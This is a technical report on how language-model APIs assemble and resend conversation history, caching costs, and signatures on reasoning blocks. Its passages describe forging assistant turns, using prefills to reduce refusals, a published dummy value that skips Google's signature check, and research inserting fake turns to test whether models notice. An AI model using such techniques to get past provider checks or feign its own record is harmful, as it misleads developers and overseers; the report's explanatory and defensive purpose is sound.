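# How conversation history reaches a language model, and why the model cannot verify which turns it wrote

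## What a conversation is to a language model API

A large language model is a program that takes in text and writes more text to follow it. Engineers make one by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the program predicts text well. They then train it further so that its continuations read like the replies of a helpful assistant. Most people use such a model through a chat product such as ChatGPT or Claude. Other software uses it through an application programming interface (API), a service that receives a request from a program and sends back a response.

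A chat with a language model is usually a series of separate jobs, although it looks like one continuous exchange on the screen. Each time the user presses "send", a program puts together a written record of the exchange so far and passes it to the model, which writes one reply and stops. The next reply starts from a new copy of the record. If somebody has changed the record in the meantime, the model gets the changed version. The model's information about its own earlier replies therefore depends first of all on who keeps the record.

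### Tokens, messages and roles

Software first cuts the text into tokens, each of which may be a whole word, a piece of a word or a single character. For Claude models, a token is about 3.5 characters of English, according to the *Glossary* published by Anthropic, Claude's developer. A model can handle only a limited number of tokens at once. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines the context window as the maximum number of tokens in a single request, including the input, the reply and any reasoning that comes before the reply. Some writers also use "context window" for the text inside that limit, which causes confusion because a model with a large window may have received very little text.

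Anthropic's current flagship models can take up to a million tokens of context, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to its lesson for general readers, *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. In the lesson, Anthropic divides everything Claude knows about the world into what training put into the weights and what the current context contains.

The text in a request is a list of messages, each with content and a label, called the role, that marks whose message it is meant to be. The usual roles are system (standing instructions), user (the person's input), assistant (the model's replies) and tool (results from programs the model has called, such as a search engine). The details vary by provider. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, "system" covers only messages that OpenAI adds, and application developers get a separate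 "developer" role. A turn is one party's contribution to the exchange, often a single message. The conversation history is the ordered list of earlier messages that the model receives before it writes the next one.

OpenAI defines an assistant message as one "sampled from the language model", meaning that the model picked its output token by token. This is what the label normally means, but the format doesn't enforce it. According to the same document, the application sets the role, not the model, and developers can send any sequence of messages, including "assistant" messages that the assistant never generated. In this report, an assistant turn is any message with the assistant label, whoever wrote it, and a synthetic assistant turn is one that the calling program wrote or changed.

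### Who keeps the record

A stateless API keeps nothing between requests, so the client (the program that calls the API) has to send the whole conversation every time. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the company's main interface as stateless by default, and OpenAI calls each text generation request "independent and stateless". In an example from Google's *Getting started* guide, a user mentions having two dogs in the house and then asks how many paws are in the house. The question can't be answered on its own. For the model to answer eight in stateless mode, the client must send the question together with the first message and everything the model produced in between.

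Each reply is thus the output of one request and then, as Anthropic puts it, "part of a future input". The token counts in Anthropic's examples reflect this. A greeting sent by itself comes to 12 input tokens, and a list that holds the greeting, the reply "Hello!" and a new question comes to 30. The assistant label does not guarantee that the model wrote a message. Anthropic presents the "Hello!" as a reply that the developer typed in, and its guide explains that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude".

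Providers also offer server-side state, in which the provider stores the conversation and the client refers to it by an identifier. Google recommends this for most chat applications. Storing the record with the provider changes who can easily alter it. The model still has no memory of its own, so it must receive the earlier text as input, and OpenAI bills that text as input on every request.

In the simplest case, the client is a developer's server, which keeps conversations in a database. Anyone who can write to that database can change an assistant turn. A bug in the code that assembles the request can also change one.

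On a chat web page, the user may also be able to alter the conversation history. AI SDK's *Chatbot Message Persistence*, a guide to a toolkit for building such pages, shows two designs. In the first, the user's browser sends the full list of messages to the developer's server, which converts the list and passes it to the model. A user who knows how to alter what a browser sends could rewrite the model's earlier replies, and the guide's simple example doesn't check them against the originals. In the second, the browser sends only the newest message, and the server adds it to its own stored copy of the conversation. The user can then no longer edit old turns, but the developer still can.

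The client may also be an agent framework, a program that lets a model work through a long task by running tools and feeding the results back. One example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic, it saves each session as an ordinary file on the user's machine, with messages, tool calls and results on separate lines, and loads the conversation from that file when the user resumes the session.

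Even an honest client usually sends more than what the two parties typed. Applications put instructions and notes saved from earlier conversations before the user's first message. OpenAI may also insert system messages that the developer does not know about. OpenAI notes that the assistant in an API application cannot determine whether there is an end user distinct from the developer.

### An altered answer

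For example, a user asks for 17 × 24. The client sends a request with one user message, and the model correctly answers 408. The client saves the question and answer, then changes the saved answer to 418, perhaps because of a software fault, a researcher's script or a user's prank. When the user types "add 10", the client sends three messages: the original question, an assistant turn that reads 418, and the new instruction.

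The model may add ten to the recorded 418 and reply 428. Or it may redo the multiplication, get 408, and reply 418. A bare reply of "418" is therefore ambiguous, because the model could also have repeated the altered answer without adding ten. Redoing the multiplication takes no memory of the conversation, since any capable model can work out that 17 × 24 is 408 whatever the record shows.

The model wrote 408 a minute ago, in a computation that ended when the response was sent. That computation did not change the model's weights. The saved text was the only record of it that the client could have sent back, and the client has overwritten that text. Anthropic divides a model's knowledge into what comes from training and what is in the current context, and the earlier answer is in neither.

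A model that detects the error therefore still cannot tell where it came from. If it apologises for its earlier mistake and gives the right product, the arithmetic is correct, but the model has admitted to a mistake it did not make. If it instead objects that somebody changed its answer, the objection is true. But the model would have received the same three messages, word for word, if it had written 418 itself, and it could have made the same objection then.

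### Verifying authorship and guessing it

Who or what produced a piece of text is its provenance, as distinct from the label it carries. At least four pasts lead to the request in the example. The model wrote 408 and the client changed it; the model itself wrote 418; a different model wrote 418 before the application switched to this one; or a developer typed out the whole exchange by hand. Let *h* stand for what really happened, *x* for the text that the model receives, and *r* for its reply. The model computes its reply from *x*, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and *h* enters only through the text. Hence

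P(*r* | *x*, *h*) = P(*r* | *x*).

Once the input text is fixed, who actually wrote the earlier turns does not affect the probability of any reply, including any reply to "Did you write this?" A more capable model would have the same limit, because the limit comes from the input.

To verify who wrote a turn, a model or its user would need something in the request that only one of those pasts could have put there, and a way to check it. The characters "418" under an assistant label don't qualify, since any client can type them. Cryptographic signatures do, and Anthropic uses them to authenticate the blocks that hold Claude's reasoning. However, the API, rather than the model, rejects an altered block, and the signature is meant to protect the reasoning. A plain-text answer like the one in the example has no such signature.

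A model can still guess whether it wrote a turn, because some texts are likelier under one past than under another. It seldom gets a two-digit multiplication wrong, so a wrong product in an assistant turn is a little suspicious. So is a style quite unlike the model's usual prose. How strongly such clues suggest tampering depends on facts outside the text, such as how often clients alter answers. In a hypothetical million conversations that contain this question, the model itself writes 418 in 1,000, and clients change the correct answer, 408, to 418 in another 100. Only 100 of the 1,100 wrong answers then come from tampering, so a model that alleged tampering each time would be wrong ten times out of eleven. If a researcher instead changed the answer to 418 in half of all the conversations, there would be roughly 500,000 alterations and only about 500 genuine errors. The same allegation would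 then almost always be right, although the model would have read identical text in both cases.

Asking the original question again cannot establish whether the model wrote 418 the first time. A second answer of 408 is evidence of what the model tends to write, and a fair reason to doubt the 418, but the first answer may still have been different. Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at the setting meant to remove most of the randomness.

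A model cannot verify from plain text which turns it wrote, for the reason just given, and better models will not change that. It may still be able to guess better than chance, and early experiments suggest that it can. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) includes a test much like the altered 408, in which the researchers put an invented answer into the history as the model's own and then ask for a final answer. Across this and two other kinds of insertion, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since deprecated, flagged between 9% and 35% of the inserted texts that went against its preferences and raised no false alarms on untouched ones. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) also found that a model could sometimes report an inserted opening, apparently by comparing it with what it had been about to write. These are good guesses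 from content, but Claude Opus 4.5 missed most of the insertions in the first study, so the evidence so far does not show that a model can reliably tell which turns it wrote.

A strange reply in the logs may come from a fault in the stored history rather than in the model. A user who asks a chatbot why it said something earlier will get an explanation of what is in the record, whether or not the record is accurate. People who test models often write assistant turns themselves, for instance to see whether a model will continue a harmful plan that it appears to have begun. Wang and colleagues warn that a model may drop the plan if it recognises that it did not write it, and so look safer than it would be with a plan of its own.

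## Assembling and resending the conversation

A client that uses a stateless API repeats the same loop throughout a conversation. It sends the list of messages, receives a response, adds that response to the list as an assistant turn, adds the user's next message, and sends the whole list again. The table shows a conversation in which a user asks for 17 × 24 and then asks for two changes to the result. This time the client resends the answers unchanged.

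| Request | Messages that the client sends, in order | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | system (instructions); user ("What is 17 × 24?") | 408 |
| 2 | system (instructions); user ("What is 17 × 24?"); assistant ("408"); user ("Add 12") | 420 |
| 3 | system (instructions); user ("What is 17 × 24?"); assistant ("408"); user ("Add 12"); assistant ("420"); user ("Halve it") | 210 |

Only the last two messages of request 3 are new. Some interfaces, including Anthropic's, take the system prompt in a separate field, but the client still sends it with every request.

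The client should append each response to the history exactly as it arrived. A response can hold reasoning and tool calls as well as visible text, and a client that copies only the text loses them. Anthropic therefore instructs developers to keep the response unchanged, and OpenAI asks them to preserve every item in the output.

The loop also runs without new input from the user. When a coding agent's model calls a tool to read a file, the client fetches the file, appends its contents as a tool result and resends the whole conversation. Such an agent might make hundreds of requests in one session, according to Anthropic's *Make long-running agents faster with message threads* (2026).

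### What resending costs

Suppose that a system prompt has 500 tokens, each question 100 and each answer 400. Request number *n* then carries the system prompt, *n* questions and *n* − 1 answers:

500 + 100*n* + 400(*n* − 1) = 500*n* + 100 input tokens.

Request 1 contains 600 input tokens and request 20 contains 10,100. The 20 requests total 107,000 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest one, because the client sends the system prompt 20 times and the first answer 19 times. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of requests, so 40 requests total 414,000 tokens, nearly four times as many as 20.

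Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At those rates, the user pays about 43 cents for the model to repeatedly process the conversation (107,000 input tokens) and 16 cents for its answers (8,000 output tokens), leaving aside any reasoning.

Prompt caching reduces this repeated processing. In most language models, the computation for each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The provider can therefore save the results for the beginning of a request, called the prefix, and reuse them when a later request begins with exactly the same tokens. If the client changes one token, the provider can reuse only the results before it, and the model has to process the rest again. Adding messages at the end, as the loop does, leaves all the earlier results usable.

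Saving the results costs extra. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists the price of writing to the five-minute cache as 1.25 times the ordinary input price for Claude Opus 4.6, and the price of reading from it as a tenth. If the client in the example caches everything it sends and never pauses long enough for the cache to expire, it writes 10,100 tokens to the cache over the 20 requests and reads 96,900 from it. This costs as much as about 22,300 ordinary input tokens, or about a fifth of the uncached cost. Reads cost less on some newer models. Anthropic halved the read price for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to a twentieth of the input price in October 2026, and set it at a fortieth for Claude Fable 5.1.

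A small change near the start can wipe out the saving. Anthropic's cache covers the tool definitions, then the system prompt, then the messages, so changing the tools prevents reuse of everything that follows. A client that writes the current time at the top of the system prompt can't reuse anything in this example. If it has caching switched on, it pays the higher writing price for all 107,000 tokens, which is 25% more than it would pay without caching. On Anthropic's recent models, the client can avoid this by adding a new system message partway through the conversation, which has the same authority as the original system prompt and leaves the beginning unchanged. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that, on the newest Claude models, the API also rejects a request if the client has changed anything before a reasoning block that it sends back.

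Caches also expire. Anthropic's lasts five minutes by default, and each use resets the timer. Writing to a one-hour cache costs more. The settings in OpenAI's *Create a conversation* include minimum cache lifetimes of 30 minutes and 12 hours. A user who returns after the cache expires may pay full price, or more, for the first reply.

A cache stores computations on whatever text the client sent, whether the model or a developer wrote it, so it is not a memory of the conversation. It can still help a developer find an accidental edit. Anthropic's *Create a Message* describes a diagnostic option in which the client identifies its previous response, and the server compares the new request with the one that produced that response and reports why it could not reuse the prefix. This would catch a client that rewrites an old turn, but not one that alters an answer straight after receiving it, as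 in the 408 and 418 example, because the previous request did not yet contain that answer.

### Stateless and server-side storage

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each offer a stateless interface and at least one that stores the conversation. The newest is Anthropic's message threads, in beta since November 2, 2026. Google now recommends its Interactions API for all new projects. It still supports the older generateContent but treats it as a legacy interface, according to Google's *Interactions API*.

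| Interface | Who stores the history for the next request | For how long | What the provider bills as input |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Chat Completions | The client | As the client chooses | The history that the client sends |
| OpenAI Responses, with `previous_response_id` | OpenAI | 30 days by default | All earlier input tokens in the chain |
| OpenAI Conversations | OpenAI | No 30-day limit | The stored history that enters each request |
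| Anthropic Messages API | The client | As the client chooses | The history that the client sends |
| Anthropic message threads (beta) | Anthropic, with a copy at the client | Expires 5 minutes after the last request; deletion within 1 hour of last use | The whole history, as without a thread |
| Google generateContent | The client | As the client chooses | The history that the client sends |
| Google Interactions API | Google | 55 days on the paid tier, 1 day on the free tier | The whole history, at standard rates |

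Caching discounts can apply whether the developer resends the history or the provider stores it. Google applies them automatically in both cases, though it finds matching prefixes more easily when it stores the history itself. With Anthropic's threads, the developer still has to turn caching on.

An interface is stateless if a later request cannot draw on earlier ones, even when the provider keeps them on file. For example, Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Claude Fable 5.2, but a client that uses the model through the ordinary Messages API must still resend every turn. A developer can also tell OpenAI or Google not to store a response. On Google's interface, the client then cannot use the response's identifier to continue from it.

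Server-side state helps mainly by keeping requests small, since uploading a conversation of hundreds of thousands of tokens takes time. Among Claude Code users, Anthropic found that threads cut the median wait for the first token of the reply by about 35% on requests of 500,000 to a million tokens. The reduction should be much smaller for a chatbot with a 10,000-token history.

When the provider stores the history, the client no longer rebuilds the list each time, so it has fewer chances to drop an answer, shuffle the order or strip out a field that the model needs. But providers differ in what they carry over between requests, so a developer who switches providers can easily make mistakes. Google's stored history covers only inputs and outputs, so the client must send the system instruction and the tools again with every request. OpenAI keeps a developer message that the client placed in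 the first input, but applies the separate `instructions` field only to the request that contains it. *Claude API* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's threads inherit both the system prompt and the tools from the first request. A chatbot that follows its instructions in the first reply but not in later ones may have lost them between requests.

The client gives up some control in exchange. API Evangelist (2026), a blog about APIs, warns that the more a developer's software relies on a record that Google holds, the more it depends on Google's service and not just on the model. Expiry is a more immediate problem. On Google's free tier, a user who returns after a weekend will find the history gone unless the client kept its own copy. Anthropic's threads are not meant to replace that copy. Cornelißen notes that Anthropic offers them on a best-effort basis: if the API cannot continue a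 thread, it returns an error, and the client has to resend the full history. Threads are also unsuitable for customers whose contracts forbid the provider from retaining any data.

The model still reads the whole history on every turn, no matter who stores it. Anthropic confirms this for threads. Agno's *Gemini Interactions*, a guide to using Google's interface from an agent framework, explains that Google's server rebuilds the full context from the stored history.

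### Writing into a stored conversation

Even when the provider stores the conversation, a client can add assistant turns it wrote itself. OpenAI lets a client create a conversation with up to 20 starting items, including messages with the assistant role. It describes such messages as "presumed to have been generated by the model in previous interactions".

The client can add more items later, again up to 20 at a time according to OpenAI. The operations in OpenAI's *Items* let it create, delete, list and retrieve items, but not edit them in place. The client can easily work around this. In the altered-answer example, it could delete the item that reads 408, add an assistant message that reads 418, and then send "add 10". To change a turn further back, it could copy the conversation into a new one, changing that turn in the copy.

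The other two providers also let a client supply the conversation history. At Anthropic, the first request in a thread contains the full conversation, including any assistant turns the developer wrote, so a client can always start a new thread from an edited history. Google says its interface accepts a list of turns as input, as well as a single string.

Storage can give people a second record to check. OpenAI saves each response for 30 days by default, and developers can retrieve it or view it in their logs. A developer who wonders whether the model wrote 418 can look up the original response and find 408. This lets the developer, though not the model, verify authorship, provided the developer trusts OpenAI's log.

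### Faults in assembly and their symptoms

Few mistakes in assembling the conversation cause an error message. The model replies to whatever list of messages it receives, usually in fluent and plausible prose, so the developer has to trace the bug from an odd answer.

The simplest fault is a missing assistant turn, which happens when the client saves the user's messages but not the replies. The fault can go unnoticed if the model can work out the missing reply. If request 2 in the opening table had lacked the "408", the model would have received "What is 17 × 24?" and "Add 12", and could still have answered 420 by redoing the multiplication. The fault becomes apparent when the user refers to something that only the reply contained. If the model suggests three café names and the user asks it to shorten the second, a request without the model's reply will produce either a question about which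 names the user means or made-up names.

Checking token counts is a better test than reading the replies. In the 20-request example, each request should have 500 more input tokens than the one before. A rise of only 100 means the client left out an answer. Providers report the number of input tokens with each response, so a developer can automate this check, allowing for answers of different lengths.

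Messages can also arrive in the wrong order. If a user sends a second question before the first answer comes back, a client that stores messages as they arrive will record both questions and then the first answer, which looks like a reply to the second question. The model may then apologise for answering the wrong question, or answer one question behind for the rest of the conversation. If the jumbled list ends with an assistant turn, Claude models up to the 4.5 generation continue that turn, and the response contains only the continuation. For later Claude models, the API returns an error, which makes the bug easy to find.

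Anthropic's API combines consecutive turns with the same role into one. In a group chat, questions from two people can therefore reach Claude as a single user turn, and Claude may answer as though one person had asked both. The client can prevent this by including each speaker's name in the text. Merging also makes a missing assistant turn harder to notice, because the API accepts the user turns on either side of it without returning an error.

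Many clients save only a message's role and text, so they lose OpenAI's `phase` field. The field marks an assistant message as either commentary, such as a note that the model is about to search for something, or a final answer. Without it, the model can treat its own progress note as a finished answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* lists early stopping among the consequences for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. When this happens, an agent says it will look into a problem and then does nothing more. A client that continues the conversation with `previous_response_id` avoids this problem because OpenAI's stored copy still has the field.

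Mixing two users' histories is the most serious of these faults, since it can expose private information. A server might keep one list of messages in memory for all its visitors, or look up a conversation under the wrong identifier. If Ana has been asking about a medical prescription and Ben then asks about opening hours, the model receives both questions as if one person had asked them. It may call Ben by Ana's name or offer to continue with the prescription. The model did write the assistant turns in Ana's history, but it wrote them for Ana, not Ben. An unexpected jump in the token count is a warning sign. Server-side state removes the shared list but makes it more important to use the right identifier, because one wrong value brings in another person's entire history.

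Finally, many clients drop the oldest messages once the history passes a limit set by the developer. In the 20-request example, a client with a limit of 8,000 tokens would start cutting at request 16. If it cuts strictly from the front, the system prompt goes first, and the chatbot loses its instructions in the middle of the conversation. Otherwise, the user's earliest requirements are dropped, and the model contradicts them. Often the only sign of the cut is that the token count stops rising.

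When a response reaches the token limit, OpenAI marks it as incomplete. This sometimes happens before the model has produced any visible text, and OpenAI advises developers who are starting out to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. A client that ignores the mark saves a partial answer as though it were complete. In the next request, the model receives an assistant turn that breaks off mid-sentence, with nothing to show that a limit cut it short.

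## Returning the model's output, and writing turns in its name

Developers also write assistant turns on purpose. Providers accept these turns without proof of who wrote them, but they treat the model's reasoning more strictly. The client receives this reasoning in encrypted form and at certain points has to send it back unchanged. The provider may reject the request if any of it is missing or altered.

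### Why clients write assistant turns

Developers often write turns in the model's name to give it worked examples. A developer who wants short, uniform labels for customer emails can begin the conversation with a few invented exchanges, each with an email in the user turn and the ideal label in the assistant turn. The model then tends to label the next email the same way.

Applications also switch models partway through a conversation, perhaps to save money on easy questions or because the first model refused. The new model receives the old one's replies as assistant turns. Anthropic supports this even when the other model belongs to a different company. The client adds that model's turn to the end of the history as text and tool calls, and Claude's own earlier reasoning stays valid. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a history assembled from mixed sources passes validation even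 if not every assistant turn starts with a reasoning block.

Other synthetic turns record something the client did itself. A travel application might look up the customer's booking before the model's first reply. It can then write this into the history as a tool call by the model, followed by the result, so that the model doesn't repeat the lookup.

Finally, researchers write assistant turns to test models, as Wang and colleagues did with their invented answers.

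The usual message format has no place to record who wrote a turn attributed to the model. A developer can store each turn's author in a field in the application's database, whether that was this model, another model, the application or a tester.

### Prefills

A prefill is assistant text that the client places at the end of a request for the model to continue. In an example from Anthropic, the user asks for the Latin for "ant" and offers three options. The developer ends the request with an assistant message that reads "The answer is (" and limits the response to one token. Claude Opus 4.5 returns "C". The response contains only the continuation, so the client has to join it to the prefill before saving the turn. Nothing in the saved turn shows which part the developer wrote and which part Claude wrote.

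A synthetic earlier turn has another message after it, so the model responds to that message instead of continuing the assistant text.

Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended prefills for skipping preambles, enforcing formats such as JSON, and keeping Claude in character during role play. Claude models after the 4.5 generation reject prefills but still accept synthetic earlier turns. With these models, a developer can no longer start Claude's next reply with "The answer is (", but can still present "The answer is (C)" as Claude's previous reply and ask whether it is sure.

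The change can break a client even if its developers never meant to use a prefill. In *Bug*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of Google's Antigravity describes sessions with two Claude 4.6 models that ran normally for several turns, then failed with a message about unsupported prefills. The user suspected that Antigravity had left an assistant turn at the end of the message list.

The replacement depends on what the prefill was for. If the developer wants JSON, Anthropic recommends structured outputs, which force the response to follow a schema and can restrict a value to a fixed set of options. For other formats, or to get rid of a preamble, the developer puts an instruction in the system prompt. An instruction doesn't guarantee how the response begins, so the client's code should check. The replacement can also use more tokens. The prefilled ant question took 42 input tokens and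 1 output token on Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's version for Claude Opus 5.5 takes 60 input tokens and 32 output tokens, because Claude reasons before it writes the letter.

Anthropic's guide announces the withdrawal of prefills but doesn't explain it. Part of the reason is probably that prefills conflict with reasoning. The model reasons before it answers, and a prefill is the start of the answer, so it leaves no room for reasoning. On the models that still accept prefills, the API treats reasoning as off whenever a request contains one. Developers can't turn reasoning off on several of the newest models. But this doesn't explain why Claude Opus 4.6 rejects prefills, since it runs without reasoning unless the developer asks for it. The guide also lists reducing refusals among the reasons developers used prefills, and a company could reasonably want to prevent that use. Anthropic has not confirmed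 either explanation.

### Reasoning blocks

Many current models reason through a problem before they answer it. OpenAI and Anthropic don't show clients the raw reasoning, but the model may need it again in the next request. A stateless API therefore gives the client an encrypted copy to store, and the server decrypts it when the client sends it back.

In Anthropic's version, described in *Thinking*, each reasoning block has a `signature` field containing the full reasoning in encrypted form. The API also uses this field to verify that Claude generated the block. Any readable text in the block is a summary written by a different model, and on many Claude models the API omits it by default. If a client adds text to the empty summary and sends the block back, the API ignores that text and uses the encrypted copy.

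A client of OpenAI's API that uses server-side state can refer to the reasoning by an identifier. A stateless client has to ask for the encrypted version in every request. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025) explains that, for organisations that forbid data retention, the server decrypts the reasoning in memory, uses it for the next response and then discards it. Google attaches encrypted "thought signatures" to parts of the response.

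All three providers care most about reasoning during tool use. When a model calls a tool, its response stops partway through a task. The result arrives in a new request, and without the earlier reasoning the model has to work out again why it made the call. The Google Cloud edition of *Thought signatures* compares the signature to a "save state". In 2025, OpenAI found that returning the reasoning improved results on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, by a modest amount, about 3%. OpenAI's models have changed a good deal since.

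| Provider | When the client should return reasoning | If the client leaves it out | Reasoning from earlier turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Required with tool results; recommended otherwise | Claude works without it, sometimes with no error | Newer models keep it; older ones lose it when the user sends a new message |
| OpenAI | Strongly recommended during tool use, for everything since the last user message | The model may do worse | The server ignores items that are not relevant |
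| Google (Gemini 3) | Required for tool calls in the current turn; recommended otherwise | An error for tool calls; possibly poorer answers otherwise | Recommended, but not checked |

The last column reflects a difference in approach. In 2025 OpenAI advised that ordinary conversation did not need the reasoning from earlier turns, because it had trained its models to perform best without it. Anthropic's Opus models since 4.5, its Sonnet models since 4.6 and Claude Haiku 5.5 instead keep the reasoning from all earlier turns, which takes up space in the context window and is billed as input. Anthropic reports no loss of quality from keeping it.

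A developer therefore can't tell from the request alone how much of its earlier reasoning the model received. The same list of messages may reach an older Claude model without the old reasoning and a newer one with it. Some models also can't read reasoning blocks that another model produced. For instance, Claude Opus 5.5 can't read those from Claude Fable 5.1, so the API silently drops them after a switch from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 can read them again if the client switches back and has kept them.

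### Google's flight-and-taxi example

Google's *Thought signatures* follows one task through three requests. The user writes, "Check flight status for AA100 and book a taxi 2 hours before if delayed."

1. The client sends the user's message and descriptions of two tools. The model responds with a call to the flight tool for AA100, and Google attaches signature A to it.
2. The client runs the tool and learns that the flight is delayed, with departure at 12 PM. It sends the user's message, the call with signature A, and this result. The model responds with a call to book a taxi for 10 AM, which carries signature B.
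3. The client books the taxi. It sends everything so far, including both signatures, along with the news that the booking succeeded. The model responds with ordinary text.

Google counts all of this as one turn with three steps, because the user has sent only one ordinary message. The API treats the most recent user message that is more than a tool result as the start of the current turn, and requires a signature on the first tool call in every step after it. If the client had lost signature A by the third request, a Gemini 3 model would have returned an error, even though signature B was in place.

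Now suppose the user asks about the weather at the destination. This message starts a new turn, so the flight and taxi calls belong to the previous one, and Google does not check signatures on previous turns. The client could drop both signatures without causing an error. It could also add an earlier call that the model never made, such as a hotel booking, and the check would not detect it.

If the model calls two tools at once, for example to check the weather in Paris and London, only the first call has a signature. The client must return the signature on that same call and list both calls before either result. If it puts each result directly after its own call, it gets an error.

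Google also lets clients include tool calls that the model did not make. A client that ran the tool itself, or is importing a history from a model that produces no signatures, can put a published dummy value, such as `skip_thought_signature_validator`, in place of the signature, and the API skips the check. Google strongly discourages this and tells its cloud customers to treat it as a last resort because it makes the model perform worse.

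Google's check cannot prevent forgery, because anyone can type the dummy value. It does catch clients that accidentally drop the model's reasoning, which is a much more common problem.

### What a valid signature proves

Anthropic's newest models have a stricter check. If the client changes anything that comes before a reasoning block, that block fails. The API then returns an error or, if the developer has chosen this option, drops the failed blocks and continues. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 apply the check to every account. On Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, it applies by default only to accounts created since August 31, 2026.

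Suppose that Claude reasons before it answers in the example where the client changes 408 to 418. Its response is then a reasoning block followed by the text "408". The client leaves the block alone, changes the text to "418" and sends both back with "add 10". Under Anthropic's rule the request should pass, because everything before the block is unchanged and the altered answer comes after it. Claude then receives its own unaltered reasoning, which arrives at 408, next to an answer that reads 418. The mismatch strongly suggests that somebody changed the answer, but it doesn't prove it, because a model can also reason correctly and then write down the wrong number.

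If Claude reasons again before its next reply, the API ties the new block to the current history, which contains 418. If a developer later notices the error and restores the original 408, that block will fail the check. The check only detects changes made after Claude wrote a block, so passing it doesn't establish that the history was accurate at the time.

Outside tool use, the client can also avoid the check by removing all the reasoning blocks from earlier turns. The API then has nothing to compare, and the client can rewrite the plain text as it likes. Anthropic lets clients leave out this reasoning, although not a block that sits between two others they keep, so a missing block doesn't show that Claude did not write the turn.

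So a valid signature proves that Claude produced that reasoning block. On models with the stricter check, it also proves that the content before the block has not changed since. The signature does not cover the plain answer beside the block.

According to Anthropic, the check is meant to hinder distillation, in which somebody trains a new model on another model's output. People who do this without permission often edit the earlier turns of a conversation to extract Claude's reasoning, which is why the check enforces an unaltered history. Anthropic did not design it to authenticate answers.

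The check also addresses a weakness that the cryptographer Matthew Green described in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (May 2026). He reported that OpenAI and Anthropic rejected altered reasoning blocks but accepted unaltered ones in other sessions and even other accounts. Anthropic now ties each block from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 to the account that produced it, or to a linked account. In any other account, the API drops the block and continues without it. Anthropic says this is partly for privacy, because encrypted reasoning may contain private information that someone reviewing a transcript before sharing it wouldn't notice. Blocks from Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 still work across accounts, subject to the check on what came before them.

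These checks can produce two similar errors. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* distinguishes an invalid signature, which means that the block itself is damaged, from an invalid signature on a block "bound to a different conversation", which means that something before the block has changed. In the second case, correcting the code does not fix an existing conversation, because the saved history still contains the edit. The developer also has to remove the affected reasoning or tell the API to drop it.

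### An illustration: authenticating whole turns

A provider could extend this protection to plain answers. The hypothetical design below uses a message authentication code (MAC), a short string calculated from a text and a secret key. Without the key, nobody can feasibly produce the right code for a new text.

Let *K* be a key that only the provider holds, *m* the name of the model, *aᵢ* the *i*th assistant turn, and *cᵢ* everything that came before it, including the system prompt and tools. Whenever the model writes a turn, the provider returns it with the code

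*tᵢ* = MAC(*K*; *m*, *cᵢ*, *aᵢ*).

The client stores the code and sends it back with the turn. The provider recalculates it from the text it receives and compares the two. In the arithmetic example, this would separate several pasts that look identical in plain text:

| What happened | Result of the check on "418" |
|---|---|
| The model wrote 408 and the client changed it | Invalid or missing code |
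| The model itself wrote 418 | Valid code |
| Another model from the same provider wrote 418 | Valid code that names the other model |
| Another provider's model wrote 418 | No valid code |
| A developer typed the exchange by hand | No valid code |

The code has to cover the earlier text as well as the answer. Otherwise a client could ask the model to reply with only the number 418, get a valid code for that reply, and move it into the conversation about 17 × 24.

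Even so, a valid code would prove only that the model once gave this answer to this history, not that the answer was typical or that any user saw it. The client can send the same question repeatedly and keep whichever answer it prefers. If the model writes 418 once in a thousand attempts, as in the earlier hypothetical, the client would need about a thousand tries on average to get a 418 with a valid code. A client could also remove the end of a conversation without invalidating the earlier codes.

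The calculation takes little computing time. A million tokens of English is about 3.5 million characters, which an ordinary server can process in a fraction of a second. Edits are a much bigger problem. In the 20-request conversation described earlier, the last request contains 19 answers. If the client deleted the first question and answer to save 500 tokens, the codes on all 18 remaining answers would fail. Correcting a typo in the system prompt would invalidate all 19 codes.

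Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* lists many problems of this kind that Anthropic's check on reasoning blocks already creates. The check fails if the client adds a reminder to one request and removes it from the next. It also fails if an image link later delivers a different file, because the API compares the contents rather than the address. Clients can still add messages at the end, change settings such as the output limit, or have Anthropic's server shorten the history, which does not count as an edit. Some edits are unavoidable, such as deleting a password that a user pasted in. In that case, Anthropic tells developers to remove every reasoning block after the place where the password first appeared, and Claude then has to work without that reasoning.

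Moving a history to another provider would also cause trouble, because that provider would not have the key and so could not check the codes. The first provider could instead use a public-key signature, which anyone can verify but only the first provider can create. Outsiders could then also prove what the model had written in a leaked conversation, which users might not want. Checks also sometimes fail on authentic text. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) reports that on January 23, 2026, customers who mixed traffic between Anthropic's own API and two cloud platforms got invalid-signature errors for several hours. Some responses from that period could still cause errors after the repair if the client sent them to a different platform.

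Codes of this kind would be useful evidence for a developer or an auditor, but by default they would give the model no information. The provider's ordinary software checks them before the model receives any text. If the software passes on the same text whether the check succeeds or fails, the model's reply cannot depend on the result, just as it cannot depend on who wrote a plain-text turn.

To change this, the provider would have to put the result into the input, for example in a note that the second assistant turn had failed its check. The model could then take the failure into account, provided that clients could not write an identical note themselves. The provider could also reject every history that contained an unverified assistant turn. If the model's training had covered this policy, the model could infer that any assistant turn it received was authentic. But the policy would rule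 out conversations that began with another company's model, worked examples, and records of the client's own actions.

### Who should hold the history

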